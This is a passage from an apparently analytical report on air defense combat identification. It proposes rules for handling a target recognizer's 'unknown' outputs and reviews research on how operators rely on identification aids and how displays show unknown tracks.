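One shortcut is to divide the leftover probability evenly, but each class's share then depends only on the number of classes in the list. Bodenmüller does this for a radar that watches moving targets on the ground. If the radar reports a class with a probability of 60 percent, the system divides the other 40 percent equally among the remaining classes. With the 12 air categories, "other air target" would get 3.6 percent, and it would get less if someone split "fighter" into several models.

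An "other" class can also contain very different things. None of the other 11 listed categories obviously covers a passenger airliner, so an airliner might share "other air target" with an unfamiliar weapon. From a high probability of "other" alone, a crew could not then tell whether the track was an airliner it must protect or a weapon it may need to stop. A separate class for airliners would fix that example, but private jets and allied drones could still share "other" with weapons.

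The system still has to assign an identity to a track labeled "other", and the right answer can change as forces bring in new types of aircraft. Suppose an ally brings a new drone into the theater, and the recognizer's rejection rate for friendly aircraft rises from 5 to 20 percent. The likelihood ratio of a rejection drops from 12 to 3, and the probability that the rejected, silent track in the raid is hostile drops from 92 to 75 percent, even if the new drones all have working IFF. The software hasn't changed, and a crew using last week's ratio would have no way to notice the change.

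## Rules for turning a rejection into an identity category

When a recognizer outputs "unknown," the crew still has to enter an identity category, often without knowing how frequently the recognizer rejects friendly aircraft or whose aircraft are missing from its library. Public doctrine doesn't appear to contain a rule for choosing the category. Four rules are obvious candidates, and published work on related problems gives some support to each.

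### Four policies

Suppose the recognizer has just rejected three tracks. Applied literally, the policies give them these identities:

| Policy | Airliner, neutral by flight plan | Jet, friend by encrypted IFF reply | New track, still pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always enter "unknown" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Treat the rejection as no statement | Neutral | Friend | Pending |
| Enter "suspect" when the threat is high | Suspect | Suspect | Suspect |
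| Keep the identity and attach a "not in library" note | Neutral, with note | Friend, with note | Pending, with note |

Always entering "unknown" is the simplest policy. Crews learn one response, and every display and data link can show it. Under weapons tight, it also keeps a crew from firing because of a poor match. The main objection, shown in the first two columns, is that the policy discards good evidence about the airliner and the jet, and under weapons free it makes both permissible targets. No public source appears to propose it for recognizers. The closest published case is the practice of marking crossed tracks unknown, which Farrell criticizes.

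A system can treat a rejection as if the recognizer had reported nothing. The identity then depends on IFF, route and origin, as it would in a unit without a recognizer. In Farrell's belief model, a report that assigns all belief to the whole list of types has the same effect, though he doesn't recommend it for rejections. This rule suits poor data, but it discards useful information when the recognizer rejects an echo as novel. A clean echo that matches no known type may be the first sign of a new weapon, and nobody will investigate it if the system doesn't report it.

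The case for labeling a rejection "suspect" is strongest during a mass attack, when a crew has little time and an attacker that gets through could do great damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let commanders accept weaker identification in that situation, but they don't mention rejections. Labeling rejections "suspect" also counts the threat twice if the attack has already led the commander to raise the prior odds that an aircraft is hostile.

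Relabeling an unknown track as suspect gains little. The two categories have the same permissions under all three weapons control statuses, so the change doesn't let anyone fire who couldn't fire before. It mainly changes how people interpret what the aircraft does next. Link 16 introduced "suspect" to replace "unknown assumed enemy," the label given to Iran Air 655. A commander who wants crews to look at unfamiliar tracks first can give those tracks a higher priority without changing their identity.

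Keeping the identity and attaching a note preserves the most information. Farrell's separate value for "none of these" is the closest published idea, although it is a number in a calculation, not a note on a display. But a note may never reach other units, and it doesn't tell the crew what to do. A pending track with a note stays pending unless another rule changes its identity.

The fourth policy nevertheless seems the best starting point, because a commander can get the other three from it by telling crews to ignore the note, or to treat noted tracks as unknown or suspect for a night. A system that has overwritten "neutral" with "unknown" can't restore "neutral" unless it stored the earlier entry.

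### A rule for each kind of rejection

The following table builds on the fourth policy. It is a proposal and doesn't come from any published doctrine.

| Kind of rejection | Type | Identity | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (poor data) | No change | No change | Look again when the signal or angle improves |
| Ambiguity (several types fit) | The narrowest category that covers them, plus a short list of candidates | No change from the rejection itself | Run a check that separates the candidates |
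| Novelty (no listed type fits) | "Not in library" | Keep any identity that rests on other evidence. Otherwise leave the track pending while checks continue, then enter unknown | Request another sensor immediately |

One more rule covers every row: a rejection alone never moves a track toward hostile or toward friend.

Until a unit has measured how often its recognizer rejects each side's aircraft, it should give a rejection a likelihood ratio of 1, because it doesn't know whether the true ratio is higher or lower. The ratio was 12 in one of the earlier examples and 1/12 in another, where the library held only enemy types. Using 1 makes little difference when the rejection is the only evidence. Even a ratio of 12 raises the probability that a track in the earlier raid is hostile to only 55 percent, far below the 99.5 percent required earlier for a hostile label. A unit that has measured its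 rates can use the resulting ratio together with other evidence.

When a track is ambiguous, the hard part is choosing the broader category. Farrell describes type lists as trees, and Link 16's tree has three levels: environment (such as air), platform (such as fighter), and specific type (such as F-16). A system can therefore report an ambiguous track by entering "fighter" as the platform and leaving the specific type blank.

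Farrell also gives a way to decide how far up the tree to go. The software takes the probability of each type, p, and compares it with the probability q that the type would have if its category's total were spread evenly over all the category's members. The difference between the two is

D = sum of p × ln(p/q) over all types

and the loss is 1 − e^(−D). The software reports the most concise level whose loss stays below a limit that the designer has set.

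The earlier ambiguous track had 55 percent on F-16 and 45 percent on MiG-29. If the category "fighter" contained only those two types, reporting "fighter" would lose 0.5 percent. If it contained ten types, the loss would be 80 percent, because "fighter" would include eight types that the recognizer had ruled out. The same output can therefore justify a broad label in one library but not in another.

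This measure ignores allegiance. In the earlier example, reporting only "fighter" would omit the most useful finding, that the aircraft is either an F-16 or an F/A-18 and only friendly forces fly those types, so the table adds a list of candidates. Farrell objects that a busy operator can't use a list of every plausible type. That is a fair objection to a list of ten, but two or three candidates seem manageable. When all the candidates belong to one side, the crew may count the list as evidence about allegiance, although the recognizer's failure to choose between them adds nothing to that evidence.

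### When the rejection conflicts with an existing identity

A recognizer can issue a novelty rejection for a track that already has an identity. The crew's response should depend on why the track was given that identity.

- If a friend gave a valid encrypted reply, the track stays a friend. The likeliest explanation is a gap in the library. The crew should still check that the reply came from this aircraft, since the Vincennes crew attached another aircraft's reply to the airliner.
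- If radar followed a hostile track from an enemy airfield, the track stays hostile. An unfamiliar type doesn't change where it took off.
- If the only reason for the identity was an earlier match by the same recognizer, and a clean second look from a different angle fits nothing, the identity goes back to unknown. The crew has lost its reason for the old label. It hasn't gained a reason for the opposite one.

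In the last case, the second look should be from a clearly different angle, and the new result should persist. Otherwise, the label on a turning aircraft could alternate between "hostile" and "unknown" as the match appears and disappears.

Suppose a neutral track has a flight plan that lists an Airbus A320. If the library has no A320, the crew should expect a novelty rejection, and it doesn't conflict with the flight plan. If the library does have one, the rejection is somewhat surprising. Suppose the recognizer rejects 5 percent of real A320s and 90 percent of aircraft of unlisted types, and that one in 1,000 tracks that match a flight plan is really an unlisted type. The rejection multiplies the odds of an unlisted type by 18, which gives a probability of 1.8 percent. That justifies a radio call to the pilot, but the track should stay neutral.

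All of this requires the system to store the reason for each identity.

### When weapons are free

Under weapons free, a unit may engage both pending and unknown tracks, so labeling a track "pending" instead of "unknown" does not protect it. The software should never change "neutral" to "unknown" automatically, and doing so is most dangerous under weapons free because a unit may then engage the track.

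The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that a track not identified as friendly may need further assessment based on its position, the rules of engagement and the weapons control status. A commander could use that latitude to require at least one other fact that points to an enemy before the crew fires on a track marked "not in library." The track's presence in an area that the commander has closed to friendly and civil aircraft would count, as would an attack in progress. In a properly closed area, this requirement adds no delay because every intruder meets it on entry. Elsewhere, it will sometimes delay a shot at a real attacker.

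A change of status also needs a rule. A track may have been unknown for an hour under weapons tight without worrying anyone. When the order changes to weapons free, the crew may fire on it although nothing about the aircraft has changed. Someone should review the list of unknowns before the new order takes effect, starting with those that a recognizer has marked.

### When pending becomes unknown

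The rule table leaves a track pending while checks continue, so it needs a rule for when to stop. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential test during the Second World War to check batches of munitions without inspecting more items than necessary. The test also suits a track, because evidence about an aircraft arrives piece by piece.

The crew, or its software, keeps a running likelihood ratio. It starts at 1, and each new piece of evidence multiplies it. The commander chooses two error rates in advance. Let α be the share of friendly aircraft that the test may call hostile, and β the share of hostile aircraft that it may clear. Wald's limits are

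upper limit = (1 − β)/α

lower limit = β/(1 − α)

With α = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the upper limit is 0.95/0.001, or 950, and the lower limit is 0.05/0.999, or about 0.05. The test stops when the ratio reaches 950, which favors hostile, or falls to about 0.05, which favors not hostile. If the result is not hostile, whether the aircraft is a friend or a neutral depends on what the evidence was. The test continues while the ratio is between the two limits.

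Any run of evidence that reaches the upper limit is at least 950 times as common among hostile aircraft as among friendly ones. So even if every hostile aircraft produced such a run, at most one friendly aircraft in 950 would.

The test suggests a clean boundary between the two categories:

- A track is pending while its ratio is between the limits and the crew still has planned checks to run.
- It becomes unknown when the crew has run them all, or has no more time, and the ratio is still between the limits.

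This use of the test is this report's own analysis. Wald assumed that the tester could always take another observation, so his method has no output that corresponds to "unknown."

If the unit has measured its rejection rates, the rejected, silent track from the raid has a ratio of 12 × 10, or 120. It would still be pending, despite a 92 percent probability that it is hostile. If radar had also tracked it continuously from an enemy airfield, and that evidence had a ratio of 50, the combined ratio would be 6,000 and the test would stop.

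A series of rejections by the same radar should count as one piece of evidence, because looks at the same object with the same library share a cause. If each rejection counted separately, three in a row would give 12 × 12 × 12, or 1,728, and the software would label an aircraft hostile merely because its type was missing from the library.

The rule should also account for the prior odds, which Wald's limits leave out. In the raid, with ten friendly aircraft for each hostile one, 99 percent of the tracks that cross the upper limit are hostile. In the mostly friendly sky, with 4,000 friendly aircraft for each hostile one, only 19 percent are hostile, because about four friendly aircraft cross the limit for each hostile one. A commander who wants 99.5 percent certainty, the figure from the earlier costs, needs a likelihood ratio of 1,990 in the raid and 796,000 in the mostly friendly sky. Weak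 clues rarely add up to a ratio as high as the second, so hardly any track there should be labeled hostile on such clues alone.

### When time runs out first

In an earlier example, an aircraft appeared 100 kilometers away and the last useful moment to launch came 200 seconds later. Suppose the final decision, including a call to higher headquarters, takes 50 seconds. The track should then change from pending to unknown after 150 seconds, even if some checks remain. The crew shouldn't start a check that can't finish by then, which rules out waiting for a fighter five minutes away but leaves time for another IFF interrogation.

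Running out of time adds no evidence about the aircraft, so it shouldn't change the likelihood ratio. It does change the penalty for waiting, which, combined with the earlier penalties, leaves a single threshold of 91 percent. The track from the raid is just above it, at 92 percent. If the rejection has a likelihood ratio of only 2.4 instead of 12, the track is at 71 percent, well below the threshold.

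Someone might therefore order a shot at a track the crew can't identify. That order belongs to the person with engagement authority, who should give it as a decision to engage an unknown. The crew shouldn't relabel the track "hostile" to make the shot fit weapons tight, because other units would see the label and assume that somebody had proof the track was hostile. Relabeling would also loosen the error limit without approval. If the crew calls a track hostile at a ratio of 120 because time has run out, the guaranteed limit on friendly aircraft called hostile rises from one in 950 to one in 120.

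One check, the "lethal interrogation" described in DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, can still run after the decision. A reply to it should cancel the shot.

### Three tracks

Here is how the rules treat three aircraft. All the likelihood ratios are invented, and the example assumes that the clues are independent.

| Evidence | Returning jet | New drone | Airliner off its route |
|---|---|---|---|
| No encrypted IFF reply | 10 | 10 | 10 |
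| Recognizer | Poor data: 1 | Not in library: 1 | Two candidates, neither flown by the enemy: 1/10 |
| Airspace rules | In the return corridor: 1/12 | Outside any drone route: 3 | Off its route: 5 |
| Civil code | None expected: 1 | None expected: 1 | Correct: 1/5 |
| **Running ratio** | **0.83** | **30** | **1** |

All three are between 0.05 and 950, so all three are still pending.

A friendly fighter returns from enemy territory with a dead transponder. It is far away and flying straight at the radar, and the recognizer reports that the data are too poor to judge. Under the rule table, this report doesn't change the jet's identification. The air defense crew's best check is the jet's own Link 16 broadcast, which is positive identification if it matches the radar track. If a match has a ratio of 1/900, the total falls to about 0.001, and the jet is identified as a friend.

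If the fault has also cut power to the data link, the crew can call the pilot through AWACS or wait for a better radar angle. If neither works, the jet's presence in the corridor may justify "assumed friend" under the local rules. Otherwise, the jet becomes unknown at the deadline, and under weapons tight, units can fire on it only if they claim self-defense.

A slow drone of a new type appears 15 kilometers from a base, flying toward it at 50 meters a second. The signal is clean, but the recognizer finds no match. The track keeps its pending status, and the crew immediately asks for a camera. If the drone must be stopped at least 5 kilometers out, the crew has 200 seconds for the camera, the decision and the interceptor's flight.

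Speed alone would be a poor second check on this drone's identity. In one of Farrell's examples, a maximum speed between 15 and 70 meters a second indicates a helicopter, so software using that band would give the drone a definite but wrong category.

The crew also asks allied headquarters whether the drone is theirs. This includes any headquarters running separate missions in the area, because the Hessen's question never reached the right people. If an ally reports a drone at the same position and heading, a ratio of 1/900 lowers the total to 0.03, and the track is a friend. If the camera instead shows a type of warhead that only the enemy uses, a ratio of 40 raises the total to 1,200. In the raid, that makes the drone almost certainly hostile. In the mostly friendly sky, the probability that it is hostile is still only 23 percent, which suggests that the crew should check whether the camera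 was pointing at the right object.

If neither answer comes, the drone becomes unknown. Under weapons tight, the base can fire on it only in self-defense, and may lose people by waiting for clear signs of an attack. This is the least comfortable of the three results, and a better recognizer rule can't remove it.

A Boeing 737 has lost its radio and strayed from its route. The recognizer can't distinguish it from a P-8, a military patrol plane built on the same airframe, so it reports "large jet, 737 or P-8." In this example, the enemy flies neither type.

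A track that leaves the route may become suspect under the local identification matrix, or hostile if nothing else positively identifies it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff don't address a recognizer that has narrowed the choice to two harmless types. The local plan should specify that this result is enough to prevent a hostile label. Otherwise, the crew could treat the airliner as hostile because the recognizer couldn't tell which of the two harmless types it was.

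The crew then calls air traffic control, and a fighter flies alongside. If the pilot follows the fighter's signals, and this response has a ratio of 1/30, the total falls to 0.03 and the track is neutral again.

### Does an enemy gain by looking unfamiliar?

If a rejection never counts toward a hostile identification, an enemy has a reason to cause one. He could change an aircraft's shape or coating, attach reflectors, or jam the radar until the data are too poor to classify. His aircraft would then stay unknown, and under weapons tight nobody could fire on it.

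The gain is limited to attackers that the crew would have identified by type alone. Suppose 100 attackers approach over several weeks. The crew identifies 40 by origin or behavior, and without disguise the recognizer would identify another 50. Disguise makes it reject half of those 50, so 25 more attackers remain unknown. Suppose also that 1,000 friendly aircraft cross the area in the same period and the recognizer rejects 5 percent of them. A commander who called every rejected track hostile would then expose 50 friendly aircraft to fire to stop those 25 attackers. That is worthwhile only if missing an attacker is more than twice as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft.

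An enemy who can reshape his radar echo might also prefer to look like an airliner or a friendly fighter, since a false match can be more useful to him than no match. A rule that penalizes unfamiliar aircraft would give him more reason to imitate a familiar one.

Jamming should have its own entry in the evidence, separate from the quality rejection it causes. If the crew can establish that this aircraft is the source of the jamming, that may well indicate an enemy, but the rejection alone doesn't, because the same jamming also spoils the data on friendly aircraft nearby.

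The more serious weakness is the request for another sensor, because an enemy could send dozens of cheap, odd-looking decoys, each of which would occupy a camera or a fighter. The rules therefore need an order of priority. A sensible order starts with the tracks that will reach their deadline soonest and could do the most damage, and leaves distant or departing tracks for later.

### What other units receive

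The crew that enters "unknown" may know it means "clean signal, not in the library, IFF not yet tried," but another unit often receives only "unknown." A blank type field on Link 16 is also ambiguous, because the recognizer may have rejected the track or there may be no recognizer.

Older links explicitly merge such meanings. In Army Tactical Data Link-1, which air defense units used to exchange tracks, one value in the address field means both "no statement" and "unknown," according to a 2000 guide from the Air Land Sea Application Center. That field concerns units, not identities, but the same overlap in an identity field would make it impossible to keep the second of the four policies separate from the first.

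More information disappears when a track passes from one link to another. According to the same guide, some ships had Link 16 terminals but kept their older combat software. Translating Link 16 messages into the older format dropped their additional content, and operators couldn't see which link a message had come from. The problem seems to have outlasted that software. *Common Message Sets Across Data Links* (Wood, Garza and colleagues, Naval Postgraduate School, 2022) reports that operators can share tracks between links by hand, but that a track may lose most of its properties once it leaves its original link.

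Forwarding can also produce two records of one aircraft. The Air Land Sea Application Center explains that units must match forwarded tracks with their own to prevent duplicates, and that Patriot at the time gave operators no way to do this manually. A jet could then appear as a friend from the data link and as an unknown from the local radar and its recognizer. Under weapons free, a crew might fire on the unknown without realizing that it was the same aircraft as the friend.

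Adding a few bits to the message would solve most of the first problem. Two bits can carry four values (no rejection, poor data, ambiguous and not in library), and a third could show whether the sender had finished its checks. But changing a message standard across many countries' equipment takes years, and the older links would still drop the new bits.

Until then, units have to send the reason separately, by text message or voice. Neither is dependable in a busy fight, so a crew that receives a bare "unknown" should assume the quick checks have not been done and repeat them if there is time. Repeating an IFF interrogation takes seconds, and wrongly assuming that someone else has done it could lead to the loss of an aircraft. The first unit should also leave the track pending until it has finished its checks, because "pending" is the one part of this information that an identity field can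 already carry, at least on links and displays that have the category.

### When an identification source fails

The rules so far assume that the other sources of evidence work. The Air Land Sea Application Center's 2002 procedures for Mode 4 deal with the opposite case, in which encrypted IFF becomes unreliable across a whole theater. The center calls Mode 4 the primary means of identifying friendly platforms and wants commanders to have procedures ready for losing it. Its summary lists several possible measures without working them out:

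- changes to the identification matrix and the rules of engagement,
- more reliance on data links,
- revised weapon engagement zones, which are the areas assigned to particular weapons, and
- more emphasis on procedures for aircraft returning to friendly territory.

The procedures don't cover recognizers, but each measure has a fairly clear counterpart in the rules above. The change to the matrix is the most urgent. If friends can't answer, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the crew must stop counting it. The rejected, silent track in the raid then drops from 92 to 55 percent. Many friendly aircraft will also move into the unknown category, so a weapons-free order that was reasonable an hour earlier may no longer be reasonable.

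Data links can replace some of the missing replies from aircraft that have a terminal. Return procedures help the others, because a damaged jet can still fly an agreed route at an agreed height and speed. An enemy can copy the route, so a track that follows it should be labeled "assumed friend" at most. Moving engagement zones away from those routes reduces the number of aircraft whose survival depends on a label.

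A unit first has to notice the failure, which it can do by testing its interrogator on aircraft it already knows to be friendly. If 5 percent of friendly transponders normally fail, three known friends in a row will all be silent by chance about once in 8,000 tries. Three silent friends are therefore a good reason to suspect the interrogator or its codes before suspecting the aircraft.

The same method works for the recognizer. If it normally rejects 5 percent of known friends and suddenly rejects 40 percent, the likely cause is a bad library update, a radar fault or jamming. The unit should then treat all rejections as "no statement" and stop requesting extra sensors for them, since the requests would overwhelm whoever has to answer them. If IFF and the recognizer both fail, crews have little to go on except the airspace rules and data from the links.

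Crews also need a procedure for when IFF comes back. The identities they assigned during the outage rest on weaker evidence, and the display doesn't distinguish them from the others. Crews should interrogate every track again, beginning with the unknowns and the assumed friends, before anyone restores the old matrix or weapons control status.

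## How operators respond to a track marked unknown

A rule that defines "unknown" exactly can still fail if operators read the word as "probably enemy" or stop noticing it. Psychologists have run experiments on a similar output, mostly with simulated infantry combat rather than radar tracks. Participants used the output more sensibly when they were told how reliable it was, but an air defense crew will rarely have a reliability figure.

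### Aids that answer "friend" or "unknown"

The research grew out of friendly fire on the ground. According to DVIDS's *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties*, about 61 percent of the fratricide incidents in the 1991 Gulf War were ground-to-ground and 36 percent air-to-ground. American officials later looked at devices that a soldier points at a target. If the target replies, it is friendly, and if it doesn't, the device reports "unknown."

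Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, describes a version for individual soldiers, with a laser interrogator on the rifle and a transponder on each friendly helmet. Its "unknown" has the same possible causes as a missing IFF reply, so it differs from a recognizer's rejection. But both raise the practical question of what people do when a machine does not identify something that might be dangerous.

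Operators can rely on an aid too much or ignore help that they should have taken. Psychologists call the first error misuse and the second disuse.

### What it means to rely on "unknown" correctly

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had 24 participants do a simulated combat task with and without an automated identification aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told half the participants how reliable it was.

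To measure reliance, the researchers used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell enemies from friends (sensitivity) from how willing they are to shoot (response bias). Let H be the share of enemies that someone shoots and A the share of friends. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(A)

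response bias = −½ × (z(H) + z(A))

A negative bias means that the person shoots readily. Someone who shoots 84 percent of enemies and 16 percent of friends has a sensitivity of 2 and a bias of 0.

An "unknown" should change the operator's bias, because it changes the odds that the target is an enemy. Suppose friends and enemies are equally common, and the aid recognizes three friends out of four and never mistakes an enemy for a friend. Out of 100 friends and 100 enemies, 25 friends and all 100 enemies come up "unknown," so 80 percent of the unknowns are enemies. If mistaking a friend for an enemy is as bad as mistaking an enemy for a friend, the bias that minimizes total mistakes is ln(25/100) divided by the sensitivity, which is about −0.69 for a sensitivity of 2. The researchers compared each participant's bias with an optimum of this kind.

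The numbers below show what several ways of using the aid would produce for a person with a sensitivity of 2. They are illustrative calculations, not the study's results.

| Response to "unknown" | Enemies shot | Friends shot, if the aid misses 1 friend in 4 | Friends shot, if it misses 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid at all | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| Treat every unknown as an enemy | 100% | 25% | 50% |
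| Judge unknowns by sight, exactly as before | 84% | 4% | 8% |
| Shift to the calculated best bias | 95% or 91% | 9% | 13% |

A person who reads "unknown" as "enemy" shoots more friends than a person with no aid, even though the aid never made a friend look hostile. The last row has the fewest total mistakes but more friends shot than the row above, because the calculation gives equal weight to shooting a friend and missing an enemy. If shooting a friend is ten times as bad as missing an enemy, the best bias with the first aid becomes positive, and the person then shoots 71 percent of enemies and about 2 percent of friends. "Appropriate reliance" in an experiment therefore depends on the payoffs the experimenter chose.

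### What people did

The participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their bias to it more appropriately than those who didn't. Bryant reports that participants had difficulty estimating the reliability themselves. Their beliefs about reliability correlated with their trust in the aid, and their trust correlated with how much they relied on it, but their beliefs were not closely related to their reliance. Some participants could therefore rely heavily on an inaccurate aid simply because they had come to trust it.

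A second experiment by the same group varied how the aid was switched on and the form of its answers. These changes affected how much participants trusted the answers but generally not how much they relied on them. A buyer who tests a display by asking crews whether they trust it may therefore learn little about how much they will rely on it.

Dzindolet and colleagues studied misuse and disuse together in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001). College students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether they contained a camouflaged soldier, with or without an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. Misuse was more common than disuse at every level of accuracy. The task had no "unknown" answer and involved no firing, so it is better evidence about deference to machines in general than about how operators respond to an "unknown" output.

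*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry Friendly Fire Engagements* describes an experiment closer to real shooting. Twelve military police soldiers took part in live-fire exercises with an identification aid on their rifles that was either 100 or 60 percent reliable, while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. The darkness of the goggles had a statistically significant effect. Radar crews can't check an identification aid against their own eyes, so their position is always similar to that of soldiers wearing the darkest goggles.

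Telling people about an aid also has a drawback. In later Canadian work on automatic target detection, researchers told soldiers how reliable the system was and whether it was more likely to pick out soldiers or civilians. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Hollands said that informed participants were more likely to identify targets in line with the system's bias. This is useful if the bias matches what the commander wants. Participants also detected targets much better with the system than without it, whatever its bias.

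### Warnings and unfamiliar friends

Expectations also change how people classify a doubtful target. In an experiment that Bryant summarizes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether each soldier they met was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. Before some blocks of trials, the instructions mentioned a general threat. This warning made participants report more enemies but did not make them significantly better at finding real ones. They also mistook friends and neutrals for enemies slightly more often, a marginal effect that fits the pattern of crews who expected an attack and believed they saw one.

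Uncertainty can also make people less willing to shoot. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009), participants decided whether to shoot simulated figures whose uniforms, equipment and behavior were sometimes misleading. They demanded much more evidence before firing when friends sometimes looked or acted like enemies, and slightly less when enemies had uncertain features. Their ability to tell friends from enemies stayed the same.

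(There is some doubt about the details. Bryant's project summary, from July 2009, reports that participants shot more friends when the friends' features were uncertain. The full report, from November, finds no effect on that error. The full report is probably the better guide.)

An air defense crew that knows its allies have just brought in unfamiliar drones might therefore become too cautious about every unfamiliar drone, including the enemy's. Both experiments used infantry tasks, so this is a guess.

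### From a rifle to a missile battery

None of these experiments tested air defense operators on radar tracks. An infantryman can look at an unknown target, and his eyesight supplies most of his sensitivity. A crew looking at a bare track may have almost none. When operators can find out less for themselves, the outcome depends more on how the commander weights the two mistakes. With a sensitivity of 0.5 instead of 2, and both mistakes equally bad, the best response to an "unknown" from the first identification aid is to shoot practically every time. If shooting a friend is ten times as bad as sparing an enemy, the best response is to hold fire on about 94 percent of enemies and 98 percent of friends.

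The second difference is that laboratory researchers can tell participants how often "unknown" means an enemy, because they decide how many enemies to include. This figure helped participants, but in the field it changes with the mix of aircraft, as in the earlier comparison of a mostly friendly sky with a raid. A fixed number printed in a manual would therefore often mislead the crew.

Earlier reviews of many studies put the threshold at which automated aids start to help rather than interfere at about 70 percent reliability. Crews shouldn't make much of this figure. In *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, Monfort (2017) thinks it needs more investigation before anyone applies it to target identification, because it averages over very different tasks.

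Hawley's work on Patriot concerns real crews and real equipment, but it is a professional's account of what went wrong rather than an experiment with a comparison group. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army general described the problem to his team as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley argues that automation had turned the crews into supervisors of a machine without giving them the expertise to tell when it was wrong. He thinks that requiring a person to approve each shot adds little protection if that person has no basis for refusing.

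Patriot's crews trusted definite labels, so Hawley's account doesn't establish how they would have treated "unknown." They might have accepted it as uncritically as they accepted the missile symbol, and held fire. A crew drilled to act within a minute might also have treated it as a software fault and judged the track by its speed and heading. His remedy seems right in either case, since someone who has practiced resolving doubtful tracks can try to resolve an "unknown" instead of guessing.

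### How displays draw an unknown

Under the Army's *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, operators see both hostile and unknown tracks drawn with a solid line when a unit can engage them and a dashed line when it can't, "for any reason." Only hostile and unknown symbols can carry the marks for "engaged" and "to be engaged."

This helps someone assigning missiles see quickly which tracks are available. But it groups unknowns with enemies, and the line style doesn't show why a track is or isn't available. Under weapons tight, an unknown should presumably be dashed even when it is well within range. If the programmer took "engageable" to mean only that a missile can reach the track, the same unknown would be solid, like an enemy that the crew is free to attack. The word "any" favors the first reading, but a buyer should test how the display draws an unknown under weapons tight.

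The Department of Defense's joint symbol standard makes identity much more prominent. It shows friends in blue, neutrals in green, hostiles in red and unknowns in yellow. Each also has its own frame shape, so an operator can distinguish them without relying on color. A separate bar shows the progress of an engagement.

In the joint standard, a dashed frame can mark a provisional identity, such as pending, suspect or assumed friend. In the Army standard, a dashed line means that the unit can't engage the track. An operator who moves from one display to the other could mistake a pending track for one the unit can't engage, or an unknown the unit can't engage for one that nobody has checked. Training can deal with this confusion, but a designer could avoid it by giving dashes only one meaning.

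Shipboard operators can change much of what their displays show. The *Common Navy Warfighting Display Symbology Implementation Guide* (Davidson and Wetzel, 2007) covers dimmed symbols, text tags and filters by affiliation. It also cites a comparison in which the joint symbols for aircraft and surface ships carried significantly more information than the older Aegis ones. Operators lose that information for any track they hide. They may be tempted to filter unknowns out of a crowded display, but those are the tracks that still need to be identified.

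### Showing why a track is unknown

The best evidence on how to display an aid's reliability comes from Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson's *Beyond Identity* (2011), which grew out of the same Canadian project. Participants saw the aid's answer and its reliability either in one graphic or in two separate ones. The displays showed reliability as either a pie chart or a mesh that broke up as reliability fell. People relied on the aid more appropriately with the combined graphic, and they told friends from enemies better with the mesh than with the pie chart.

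For a track display, the combined graphic is the part to copy. A symbol that fades as the recognizer becomes less certain could be harmful, because the faintest symbol on the screen might be a new weapon. It would be safer to keep the unknown symbol at full brightness and put the reason next to it, for example:

> UNKNOWN. Clean signal, not in library. IFF: no reply. Flight plan: not checked. 90 seconds left.

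Operators can tell from this tag what to do next, which they can't from a confidence of "31 percent." If the display also shows a probability, Gardony and colleagues recommend frequencies such as "1 out of 10," which people tend to understand better than percentages. The display should show a frequency only if it is based on the current mix of aircraft.

An explanation can also lead people to rely on a machine too much. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues found that students came to distrust even a reliable aid after seeing it make mistakes. Students who knew why it might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when they shouldn't have. A crew that reads "not in library" might similarly conclude that the recognizer has assessed the situation correctly and that the track is unknown only because the database lacks an entry for it.

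In recent experiments, giving people more information about uncertainty has not always helped. Confidence figures for each case can make people rely less on doubtful advice, but they can also slow people down and leave overall performance unchanged. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested feedback meant to bring users' trust into line with the aid's performance. The feedback didn't improve how accurately people used the advice, and it added nothing to the benefit of showing more of the reasoning behind the advice. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) points out that users also have to readjust their trust when a system's performance changes or its advice conflicts with other sources. For a recognizer, that happens whenever someone updates the library or an ally brings a new aircraft.

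No public experiment appears to have compared an "unknown" shown alone with one shown with a reason on an air defense display. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap and more useful than another experiment with rifles.

### When there are too many unknowns

Operators spend time checking tracks marked unknown. Suppose 200 new tracks an hour enter a sector, one operator checks every track that the recognizer rejects, and a check takes a minute on average. In the simplest queueing model, where rejections arrive at random and some checks take much longer than others, the average time from rejection to finished check is 1/(m − r) hours. Here m is the number of checks the operator can do in an hour, and r is the number of rejections in an hour.

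| Share of tracks rejected | Rejections an hour | Average time until the check is done | Checks unfinished after 150 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 1.2 minutes | 12% |
| 15% | 30 | 2 minutes | 29% |
| 25% | 50 | 6 minutes | 66% |
| 30% | 60 | The backlog keeps growing | Nearly all, eventually |

In the earlier example, a track could stay pending for 150 seconds before it had to become unknown. At a 25 percent rejection rate, within the range Rainey and colleagues measured on familiar vehicles, two tracks out of three would reach that deadline before their checks were finished. Doing the most urgent checks first helps those tracks but delays the others.

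Boredom is the other problem. If one track in about 4,000 is hostile and the recognizer rejects 60 percent of hostile aircraft, the operator will meet a rejected attacker about once every 33 hours. Between those encounters he does about 330 checks if the recognizer rejects 5 percent of all tracks, and nearly 1,700 if it rejects 25 percent. He is unlikely to do the last of them as carefully as the first.

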